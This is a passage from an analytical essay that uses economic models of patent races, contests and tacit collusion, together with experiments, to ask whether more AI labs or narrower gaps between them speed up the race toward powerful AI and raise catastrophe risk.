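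The formula doesn't include time, and higher total spending leads to an earlier first success only if the players aren't just duplicating each other's work. Six labs that each pay to discover the same training method spend six times as much as one lab, but may not find it much sooner.

### When firms pay for their research

Models of patent races include the time it takes to succeed. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical firms each pay for their research at the start. A firm that pays more has a higher chance of success per month, and the first to succeed gets the whole prize. Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of firms rises, but the first success still comes sooner.

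A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model in *Market Structure And Innovation* by changing when the firms pay. Each firm now pays a fixed fee at the start, then pays for research continuously until one of them succeeds. With this one change, each firm invests more as rivals join.

Delbono and Lambertini (2017), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, quote the economist Jennifer Reinganum's explanation of why the effect of an additional rival depends on when firms pay their costs. If firms pay up front, another rival lowers each firm's chance of winning but not its costs, so each firm invests less. If firms pay as they go, another rival also ends the race sooner, which lowers each firm's expected costs. The expected benefit still falls, but on balance each firm has more reason to invest.

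The table shows the difference in an invented example. The example assumes that a firm's monthly chance of success rises with the square root of its spending, that there is no discounting, and that two firms take 24 months on average. Spending is scaled so that the two-firm case equals 100.

| Firms | Each firm's spending, paid up front | Months to first success | Each firm's monthly spending, paid as it goes | Months to first success |
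|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 24 | 100 | 24 |
| 3 | 89 | 17 | 144 | 13 |
| 4 | 75 | 14 | 165 | 9 |
| 6 | 56 | 11 | 186 | 6 |

AI labs pay some costs up front and others as they go. They commit to data centres years ahead, but they could stop paying for much of their electricity and staff if a rival won. A losing lab could also recover some of its up-front spending by using its chips to serve customers or renting them out. These models therefore don't show whether an individual lab would speed up or slow down if it had more rivals. In each model, though, the first success comes sooner when there are more rivals. Firms also invest more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores what its investment takes from the others.

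Both models hold the prize fixed, although a prize may be worth less in a crowded market. Delbono and Lambertini adapt Lee and Wilde's race so that firms compete to find a cheaper way to make a product they all sell. If research is productive and the cost saving is large enough to make the winner almost a monopolist, total research rises with the number of firms. If the saving is small, competition between sellers reduces the reward. In one of their examples, total research peaks at three firms. If research is unproductive or firms are impatient, a monopolist does more research than any larger group of firms.

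A race to automate AI research looks more like the case with a large saving, while the regular competition to release a slightly better chatbot looks more like the case with a small one. More labs could therefore speed up the first without doing much for the second. The peak at three depends on the numbers chosen for that example. Under some conditions, the number of firms makes no difference to total research (Sah and Stiglitz, *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*).

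### Evidence from programming contests

Programming contests on the online platform TopCoder provide some evidence on how people respond to more rivals. TopCoder divides hundreds of programmers into virtual rooms of up to 20, where they compete against each other on the same three problems for 75 minutes. A correct program earns fewer points the longer it takes, so scores reward speed as well as accuracy.

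Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 of these contests from 2001 to 2007, counting each room working on one problem as a contest. They compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for the programmers' past ratings. Room sizes varied mostly because contestants didn't divide evenly into groups of 20 and some registrants didn't show up. Neither had much to do with how good the programmers who competed were, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

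Each additional competitor lowered the average score by 4.6 points, or about 1.6 percent. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. People seem to have tried less hard when they had more rivals, but a larger room was also more likely to include an exceptional result, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The balance depended on the problem. Each extra competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points on problems that belonged to a single field and had a standard solution, such as working out how far a stack of playing cards can reach over the edge of a table. But each extra competitor raised the best score by about 2 points on problems that combined several fields, where it was harder to know in advance which approach would work. Frontier AI research probably resembles the second kind more, at least when labs are looking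 for new methods rather than scaling up old ones.

Boudreau and colleagues note that in some economic models, it is best to limit an innovation contest to two competitors so that they stay motivated. Their results suggest that a sponsor who wants the best possible solution to an uncertain problem should admit more. Someone worried about how soon the first powerful AI arrives would take the same evidence as a reason to prefer fewer competitors.

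The numbers don't apply directly to AI labs. In 99 percent of the contests, the room had between 15 and 20 competitors, and a sixteenth rival changes a person's chance of winning much less than a third one does. The contestants were also individuals working for 75 minutes, and none of them could cause a disaster for the rest.

Contestants also differ in how they respond to more rivals, which the average doesn't show. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 people in 755 software contests with random assignment. Most did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* gives a theoretical reason for this. When there are more entrants, a strong contestant can expect the best of its rivals to perform better, so it may have to work harder to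 win.

If AI labs behave similarly, the leaders will speed up when rivals join, and the labs far behind will slow down. The first lab would then finish sooner even if the average lab did less, because the leaders are the most likely to finish first.

### A race with shared danger

Patent races and programming contests lack the danger that might persuade an AI lab to slow down, but Gan's model includes it. The model covers a takeoff period that begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the period.

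The lab's compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research makes it go twice as fast. If the lab uses half its compute for research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter lengthens the period only to 22 months, because the lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means more months with dangerous systems in use. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". At a 50 percent research share, this value is 0.083. It is smaller at lower research shares, so labs that are already going slowly gain less safety from slowing down further.

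If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. In the baseline, κ is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

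A lab that considers waiting another month compares the following costs and benefits:

- **Less danger:** Each lab's research causes one Nth of the industry's danger, so one lab's delay lowers the hazard by the value of a month divided by N.
- **Later income:** The lab loses r, the monthly discount rate, because it gets everything a month later.
- **Worse odds of the prize:** The lab loses κ(N−1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

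Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces danger by at least as much as the two losses combined. Multiplying both sides by N shows that the value of a month must be at least Nr + κ(N−1)π, a threshold Gan calls the racing hurdle. A higher hurdle makes labs go faster because they stop slowing down sooner.

Another lab lowers π but adds a rival to take the prize from. The second effect is larger, so the hurdle always rises with N. In the baseline, Π is three times B and r is 0.25 percent a month. With three labs, π is 0.5 and the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

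| Labs | π | Racing hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff period, months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

In Gan's model, the third lab shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months and the fourth by another three. The fifth makes no difference, because four labs already use 95 percent of their compute for research and the other 5 percent must go to safety. Gan doesn't calculate the result for six labs, but his formula gives them a hurdle of 14 percent, so they should be at the same limit.

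Going from two labs to three raises the hurdle by 3.25 percentage points, of which 3 come from the contest for the prize. The other 0.25 comes from the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a lab's speed that the lab ignores because it falls on rivals. Without a contest, three labs would put only 0.33 percent of their compute into capability research and take 55 months.

These times describe how fast each lab works. The model leaves out luck, and all the labs arrive together, so the result doesn't depend on having more independent chances of a breakthrough. With luck included, the first lab in a crowded field would probably arrive even sooner.

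In the model, all the labs would prefer a much slower race, and even two labs move at more than twice the speed that would be best for them. If they all followed a common rule on research shares that maximised their combined payoff, the takeoff period would lengthen to 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent. One lab slowing down alone would achieve far less. The labs would also choose the slower pace if they all immediately published everything they learned about capabilities.

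### Inputs and results

Gan describes his numbers as a scenario rather than estimates. The 18-month takeoff period, the 75 percent risk, the three companies and the 40 percent risk under regulation all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan treats the 40 percent figure as the risk after a 12-month pause. He also assumed that three racing labs would put half of their compute into research, and chose the value of κ to produce that result. The three-lab row of the table is therefore mostly an input, and the model's contribution is how the other rows differ from it.

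Those differences depend heavily on κ, which nobody has measured for AI. If κ were half as large, three labs would take 29.4 months and face a 49 percent risk, which is slightly slower and safer than two labs in the baseline. If κ were twice as large, three labs would already be at the 95 percent limit. Changing κ by a factor of two therefore affects the results about as much as adding or removing one lab.

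If the takeoff period lasted 12 months at full speed and κ stayed the same, three labs would already race at the limit, and adding a fourth would not change their speed. If the full-speed risk of catastrophe were below about 12 percent, the labs would put more than half of their compute into research even without a prize, because waiting would gain them so little safety.

The jump from three labs to four is probably too large. At the 95 percent limit, labs have no compute left for customers, which is possible in the model because revenue during the takeoff period doesn't count towards a lab's payoff. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on revenue from customers to pay for their next models. Labs in the model also can't change their research share during the race, for example after an accident or when a rival pulls ahead.

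### When each lab brings its own danger

The results so far assume that an additional lab adds no danger of its own. A variant of the model instead gives every lab a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the industry total in the three-lab baseline, so a lab's delay lowers the hazard by the same amount however many rivals it has. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π, and its contest part peaks at 7.5 percent with three labs, compared with 6.75 percent with two or five.

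The months and risks below are rough interpolations between values that Gan reports for other cases.

| Labs | Racing hurdle, percent a month | Takeoff period, months | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | about 20 | about 56% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0 | about 19 | about 83% |
| 5 | 7.5 | about 20 | about 87% |

The number of labs now has little effect on speed. Five labs work about as fast as two, but the total risk is much higher. Gan did not prove that total risk always rises with the number of labs. The share of the danger that each lab brings with it therefore determines whether more labs make the race much faster or mainly add sources of danger.

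These results all concern new labs that enter with their own compute. A lab catching up has the same effect in the model, since one that was too far behind to compete for the prize becomes another contender. Splitting a lab is different because the resulting labs are smaller. Speed depends on how much compute a lab uses for research, so a lab with half the compute must devote twice the share of it to research to keep up.

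Suppose a regulator divided each of two labs in half without changing the industry's total hazard at a given speed. With two labs, the takeoff period lasts 27.7 months. The four half-size labs would face a much higher hurdle and would race at the 95 percent limit. By Gan's equations, their takeoff would last about 18 months, compared with 14.6 months for four full-size labs. Splitting the two labs would therefore speed up the race less than adding two new full-size ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for a fixed pool of resources. The calculation assumes that the smaller labs are equally good at research and all start level, which is unlikely in a real break-up.

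## Does the gap between the leaders matter more than their number?

The labs in Gan's model all start level, so an additional lab never changes how far ahead the leader is. A real newcomer might join a year behind everyone else or come within weeks of the leader. If the pressure on the leader comes mostly from the second-place lab, a newcomer that is a year behind should hardly matter.

### The lead over second place

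In one version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, all teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is enmity. If Δ is at least e, the leader takes full precautions.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety level below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the second team doesn't try to overtake. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking.

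In this model, a lead of 1 is just enough for a project to take full precautions without falling behind. If full precautions delayed a project by six months, a leader two months ahead would have a safety level of one third at an enmity of 1, or two thirds at an enmity of 0.5.

The number of teams isn't in the formula for the leader's safety, and it matters only because having more teams usually shrinks the leader's lead. If n teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and µ, the leader's average lead is µ/(n + 1). With µ and e both equal to 1, the results are as follows.

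| Teams | Average lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 86% |

The risk rises more slowly as the field grows because each added team is less likely to be among the top two. The chance is two in three for a third team and one in three for a sixth.

A newcomer's effect on the risk depends on how its capability compares with the other teams'. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, which gives a risk of 80 percent at an enmity of 1. A third team with a capability of 0.1 would leave the risk at 80 percent. A third team at 0.45 would raise it to 95 percent, because the leader would be only 0.05 ahead. A third team at 0.9 would take the lead by 0.4 and lower the risk to 60 percent.

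### When knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk

A race can become more dangerous when the competitors know how close it is. The table compares the three versions of the model for µ = 4 and e = 0.5.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 4 | 0% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 6 | 0% | 6.4% | 31% |

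The winner takes risks only if every team is weak when capabilities are private, but when all capabilities are public, even a very strong winner takes risks if the second team is close. With µ = 10, for example, two teams' capabilities are both below 1 only 1 percent of the time, but within 1 of each other 19 percent of the time.

Making capabilities public can also reduce the risk. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk with two teams is 42 percent when capabilities are public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own. Most teams in this case are fairly weak and would take risks anyway, so publicity mainly lets a clear leader take fewer risks.

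Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the result also depends on luck, which matters less when what they call "decisiveness" is higher. In their two-state model, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 10, 73 percent at 5 and 55 percent at 1. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below. When luck matters a lot, two states that learn they are level gain little by cutting corners, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing.

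The paper illustrates the model with historical races. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind. The US government made its own delayed satellite programme a priority again and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race at that time, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

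These cases were presumably chosen because they fit the model, so they are weak evidence for it. But the missile race shows that a government can race to catch up with a rival that isn't ahead. AI labs could make the same mistake about their rivals' unreleased models.

### Laggards give up and leaders relax

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. Economists' models of patent races follow the competitors step by step, so they can show what happens as a gap opens. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) includes a model in which two firms must each accumulate a fixed amount of knowledge to win a patent. In every period, a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's choice only afterwards.

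In this model, a firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader continues at the cheaper pace. Even if the follower took two steps, the leader would take at least one, so the follower would still be behind at the end of the period, and a firm that is behind has an expected payoff of zero. Two level firms both go at full speed if they are close enough to the finish for half the prize to cover the cost.

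For example, suppose the patent is worth 100, and moving one step in a period costs 4 while moving two costs 9. If both firms have four steps to go, they finish in two periods and spend 36 between them. If one firm has four steps to go and the other has six, the follower drops out, and the leader takes four periods and spends 16. A gap of two steps therefore doubles the time to discovery.

A gap of one step leads to a mixture of the two outcomes. If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the follower gives up 90 percent of the time and otherwise takes two steps. The leader takes two steps 82 percent of the time, in case the follower tries to catch up. The follower draws level only if it takes two steps and the leader doesn't, which happens less than 2 percent of the time.

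Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds luck to the research process. The leader still makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Their earlier paper, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), left out luck and found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

Experiments support parts of this theory. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play 470 two-player races based on the model by Fudenberg and colleagues. Players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. The table's predictions for players ahead or behind apply to gaps of at least two steps.

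| Position | Predicted effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 to 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 to 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 to 0.96 |

The order was as predicted, but followers kept trying and leaders relaxed much less than they should have. Persisting rarely helped the followers, since players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

Zizzo (2002) tested the 1987 model experimentally in a paper also called *Racing with uncertainty* and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and the races didn't come to resemble monopolies as the gap widened.

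AI labs that fall behind have more reasons to continue than the players in patent-race models do. A lab in fourth place can still sell its AI models, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing. Also, the leader in a patent-race model slows down only to save money, and an AI lab in the same position might spend the savings on something other than safety.

### How a laggard can get back into the race

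According to Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower keeps competing only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. A good chance of winning by luck won't keep it competing if research is unprofitable when both firms continue to the end.

A firm that is behind can become the favourite through a breakthrough. If research has two stages, it may still finish the first stage before its rival and start on the second while the rival is still working on the first. In AI, a new training method could have this effect. The leader's experience with the old method would then be worth less, and a lab a year behind could suddenly be level or ahead.

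A follower can also catch up in secret. In the model with steps, the leader relaxes too early only because it can't see what its rival is doing in the current period. If firms could see each other's progress twice as often, followers would give up at half the gap. AI labs also see each other's progress after a delay, so a leader can't be sure that a public lead of a month or two is real, as Google's sudden return to the top three in September 2026 suggests.

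A laggard can also increase the danger without catching up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. They find that a laggard may deploy a risky technology while still behind, but only if the race is very hostile and the laggard is capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low.

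A long lead could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on who is behind. An American lab with a big lead over other American labs could probably take more care. But if China's government thought that an American victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, a long American lead might make Chinese labs more willing to deploy AI systems they didn't understand.

### An experiment on falling behind

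*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave when they trail a rival. The analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs for a £2 prize. As in the game that Pham and colleagues gave to language models, unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but the winner could lose all their earnings. The chance of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

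The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both groups. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64 percent of the time. The researchers also expected a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't.

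The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to pick up chance patterns. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about 26 percent. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development when level would therefore have a 57 percent chance when one step behind. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the effect was no longer significant without players' first-round choices.

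The effect also depended on what had just happened. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest statistical model gives the following estimates.

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of each step of lead on the odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player unsafe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After choosing unsafe development, players who were ahead seem to have been more likely to choose it again. Since players made the unsafe choice 58 percent of the time overall, rounds that followed a safe choice by both players were probably a minority. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence.

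A player's position in the race also depends partly on their earlier choices. Someone who likes to take risks will both move ahead and keep choosing unsafe development, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of being ahead. A better test would assign some players to start behind their rivals, as Kassab and Xie did.

The rival's behaviour was a stronger predictor. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen it. Labs might copy each other in a similar way, and a lab with five rivals has more to copy than a lab with one. But the experiment can't show whether one careless rival among five has as much influence as a careless rival in a pair.

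The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to be unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could take the higher payments at no risk. A real lab in last place would still suffer from a disaster it caused.

### Two level projects, one leader or four close together

Three races allow a direct comparison between the number of projects and the gap between them: one with two projects tied, one with a leader and five followers a year behind, and one with four projects within weeks of each other.

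In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every project knows the others' capabilities, two evenly matched projects and four close ones are both near the maximum risk. Four might be slightly worse, because the top two are likely to be closer together. A leader with five distant followers is the safest of the three cases, and would be just as safe with one distant follower.

In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, the single leader is also the slowest. Extended to four firms, the model suggests that two level projects race hardest, because each of four level projects expects only a quarter of the prize. With the costs used earlier, two level firms would start going at full speed ten steps before the finish, while four would wait until they were four steps away.

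Extending Gan's formulas to unequal labs makes a single leader look less reassuring. In his baseline, a leader a year ahead of five equal rivals wins the commercial prize only 33 percent of the time, because arriving early is a modest advantage. Waiting another month would reduce this leader's expected gain by about 2.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for each of two evenly matched labs and 2.7 percent for each of four. These reductions are so similar that the labs' speed depends mostly on how much of the danger each one can remove by waiting.

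If the leader causes all the danger, its racing hurdle is 2.8 percent a month, compared with 5 percent for two evenly matched labs and 10.6 percent for four. If each of the six labs causes a sixth of the danger, the leader's hurdle is about 16.5 percent, and the leader races as fast as it can.

The last row of the table recalls the chance of at least one accident when each project has an independent 10 percent risk.

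| Basis for comparison | Two level projects | One leader, five distant followers | Four within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, public capabilities | near maximum risk | low risk | near maximum risk |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | full speed for longest | slow leader, followers quit | full speed near the finish |
| Gan's racing hurdle, percent a month | 5.0 | 2.8 to 16.5 | 10.6 |
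| Independent accidents | 19% | 47% | 34% |

A race with one clear leader is therefore either the safest or the most dangerous case, depending on whether the distant followers can cause a disaster themselves. If they can't, the gap matters more than the number of projects, and a fifth or sixth project adds little danger unless it gets close to the leader. But if the followers are capable of causing a disaster, a comfortable lead makes only the leading project safer, not the other five.

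By most of these measures, four close projects are at least as dangerous as two evenly matched ones, but the difference is small in the model where the gap matters most. The difference could be larger in practice because of factors other than the gap. For example, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms shift towards speed when more of them share the same resources. Four projects also create more chances for a breakthrough to change the order, so a project that gains a lead has less reason to expect to keep it.

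## Is restraint harder to sustain among three to six projects than between two?

In most of the models described so far, a project chooses its speed without expecting its rivals to retaliate later. Real labs release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so a lab that promises to slow down and then races can expect the others to race too. That threat may be enough to make labs keep a promise that no government enforces. Adding projects changes how well the threat works, mainly by changing how much a lab can gain by cheating before the others respond.

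### The threat of renewed racing

In the first payoff table for two projects, each gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a project that races when its rival slows down gets 4. If they choose only once, both race. Suppose instead that they face the same choice every few months, with no known last round, and that each slows down until one of them races, then races in every later round. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. A project that races first gains 1 in that round (4 rather than 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 rather than 3).

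Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. A cheater gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, and those later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. At a discount factor of 0.8, they add up to 4, which outweighs the gain. Cheating is worthwhile only if the discount factor is below 0.5.

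Restraint depends on the projects not knowing which round is the last. If they knew, they would all race in that round, because nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the start. Horstmann (2016) explains in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* that standard theory therefore predicts restraint almost exclusively in games with no fixed end.

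Economists developed this theory to explain tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. AI projects that slow down would face a similar temptation to cheat, although a slowdown might protect customers, whereas tacit collusion hurts them.

### How much patience is needed

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive how patient firms must be, as measured by their discount factor δ, to sustain restraint among any number of them. Suppose N identical firms share a profit of 1 per round as long as all of them show restraint. Each gets 1/N per round, which is worth (1/N)/(1 − δ) over all rounds. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit for one round and gets nothing afterwards. Restraint is the better choice if δ is at least 1 − 1/N.

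An extra rival makes restraint harder to sustain because a project that abandons restraint can take more from the others and gives up a smaller share of the benefits of cooperating.

The increase is smaller if a firm that cheats can't take everything. In quantity competition (the Cournot model), a firm can gain customers by selling more than its rivals, but it doesn't drive them out. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) uses a market with four such firms. Each gets 530 per round if all hold back and 386 if all compete. By the paper's payoff formula, a firm that cheats while the others hold back can get at most 755. It therefore gains 225 once and loses 144 in every later round, so for restraint to last, the discount factor must be at least 225/(225 + 144), or 0.61.

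A race may also end before the other projects can punish a cheat, for example because one project gains a decisive lead. The blog post *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) shows that the required discount factor is then divided by the chance that the game continues. The third column of the table assumes a 20 percent chance in each round that the race ends.

| Projects | Cheat takes everything | Cheat takes everything, race may end | Prize is divided |
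|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.83 | impossible | 0.67 |

A round is the time it takes rivals to notice cheating and respond, so these figures are easier to meet than they look. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a discount factor of 0.83 corresponds to a round of almost two years. Labs would probably notice most cheating sooner than that, so ordinary impatience shouldn't stop even six labs from slowing down together.

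The chance that the race ends is a bigger obstacle. If a project that cheats takes everything, N projects can't sustain restraint when that chance is above 1/N per round, even if they are perfectly patient. Suppose the chance is 5 percent a month. If rivals need three months to respond to cheating, the chance per round is 14 percent, which is low enough for six projects to sustain restraint. If they need six months, it is 26 percent, which is low enough for three projects but too high for four.

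The last column seems closer to AI labs' situation in 2026. In Gan's baseline, even a one-year lead leaves the prize far from certain, so a few months of cheating would gain a lab much less than the whole prize. That could change if AI takes over most research and a short lead grows into a permanent one. The figures that assume cheating wins the whole prize would then be a better guide, and the number of projects would matter more.

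Real projects also differ in size. Ivaldi and colleagues show that, with two firms, the smaller one needs a discount factor of one minus its share, because it has the most to gain from cheating and the least to lose from retaliation. If the same applies to four projects with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the smallest needs 0.90, the same as each of ten equal projects would need. The effective number of projects, 3.3 in this example, doesn't reflect this. But the calculation assumes that the smallest project could take the whole prize, which is doubtful for a lab with a tenth of the compute.

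### A safety threshold that moves

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, published in September 2026, racing can end in disaster, whereas in the grim-trigger model it is only less profitable than restraint. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits if the more capable firm is above the threshold, but there is no danger if it is at or below it.

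A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Under pacing, two firms with equal capability advance along the threshold at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, and the leader may slow down or pause in the meantime. Pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, and the leader prefers to keep racing if safety research is too far behind.

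Two cutoffs in the "effective hazard" separate the possible outcomes. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | only pacing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. When both race, each gains from its own faster progress but loses some of that gain because its rival also speeds up. If the hazard is lower than the net gain, even a perfectly reliable agreement to slow down would leave both worse off.

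A firm that slows down alone gives up faster progress. Above the upper cutoff, the hazard is high enough that a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither wants to pace alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up gets about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing. Restraint fails by that small margin, and only because the leader expects its rival to race.

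Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because the firms then give up less speed by staying at the threshold. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Spending on safety research could therefore make AI safer and an agreement easier to keep. But in the version where the hazard rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as capability research.

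The threat of renewed racing is also a strong deterrent in this model. In the middle range, if there is a limit on how high the hazard can rise, two firms can sustain permanent pacing whenever both prefer it to permanent racing. They need no extra patience, because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up, so neither can profit from cheating before the other responds.

### Progress that rivals can't see

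Labs use new models internally before they release them, so their rivals learn about some progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it, and the model earns nothing and poses no danger until it is deployed. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the firm is ahead by three months of full-speed progress when its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up because both firms have the same maximum speed.

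Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. A higher hazard allows a longer lag. With the numbers above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, pacing survives a lag seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the danger is only just high enough to make an agreement worthwhile.

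Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps by embedding evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. This fits the theory that quick responses make cheating less attractive, but evidence on how people respond to faster feedback is less clear. In a market experiment by Horstmann, tacit collusion was higher when participants chose in rounds than when they could change their choice at any time.

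### Extending the model to more projects

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so applying their results to three or six is an extrapolation. If each rival's progress reduces a firm's profit at the same rate β, the net gain when everyone races is α − (N − 1)β per unit of speed, and the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − (N − 1)β). With α = 2, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the cutoff falls from 0.85 with two firms to 0.70 with three and 0.25 with six, because firms that do each other more damage by racing gain more from stopping together.

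If rivals instead compete for the same customers, so that their combined effect doesn't grow with their number, the cutoff doesn't change. Either way, having more rivals doesn't by itself prevent restraint when everyone can see what the others are doing. If more projects also make the industry more dangerous, as several of the earlier models predict, pacing becomes even more attractive.

Secrecy probably removes some of this advantage. With several rivals, an agreement has to last through the longest delay in detecting a violation by any of them, so five transparent labs and one secretive one may be no better off than six secretive ones. A leader that slows down alone will also lose its lead to the closest follower, and a larger field is more likely to have one close behind.

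### Four are few and six are many

An agreement can also fail because some projects never join. The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1973 that, for this reason, four competitors are few and six are many. In his theory, firms first decide whether to join an agreement, which then binds those that do, so it can fail because of holdouts but not because of cheating.

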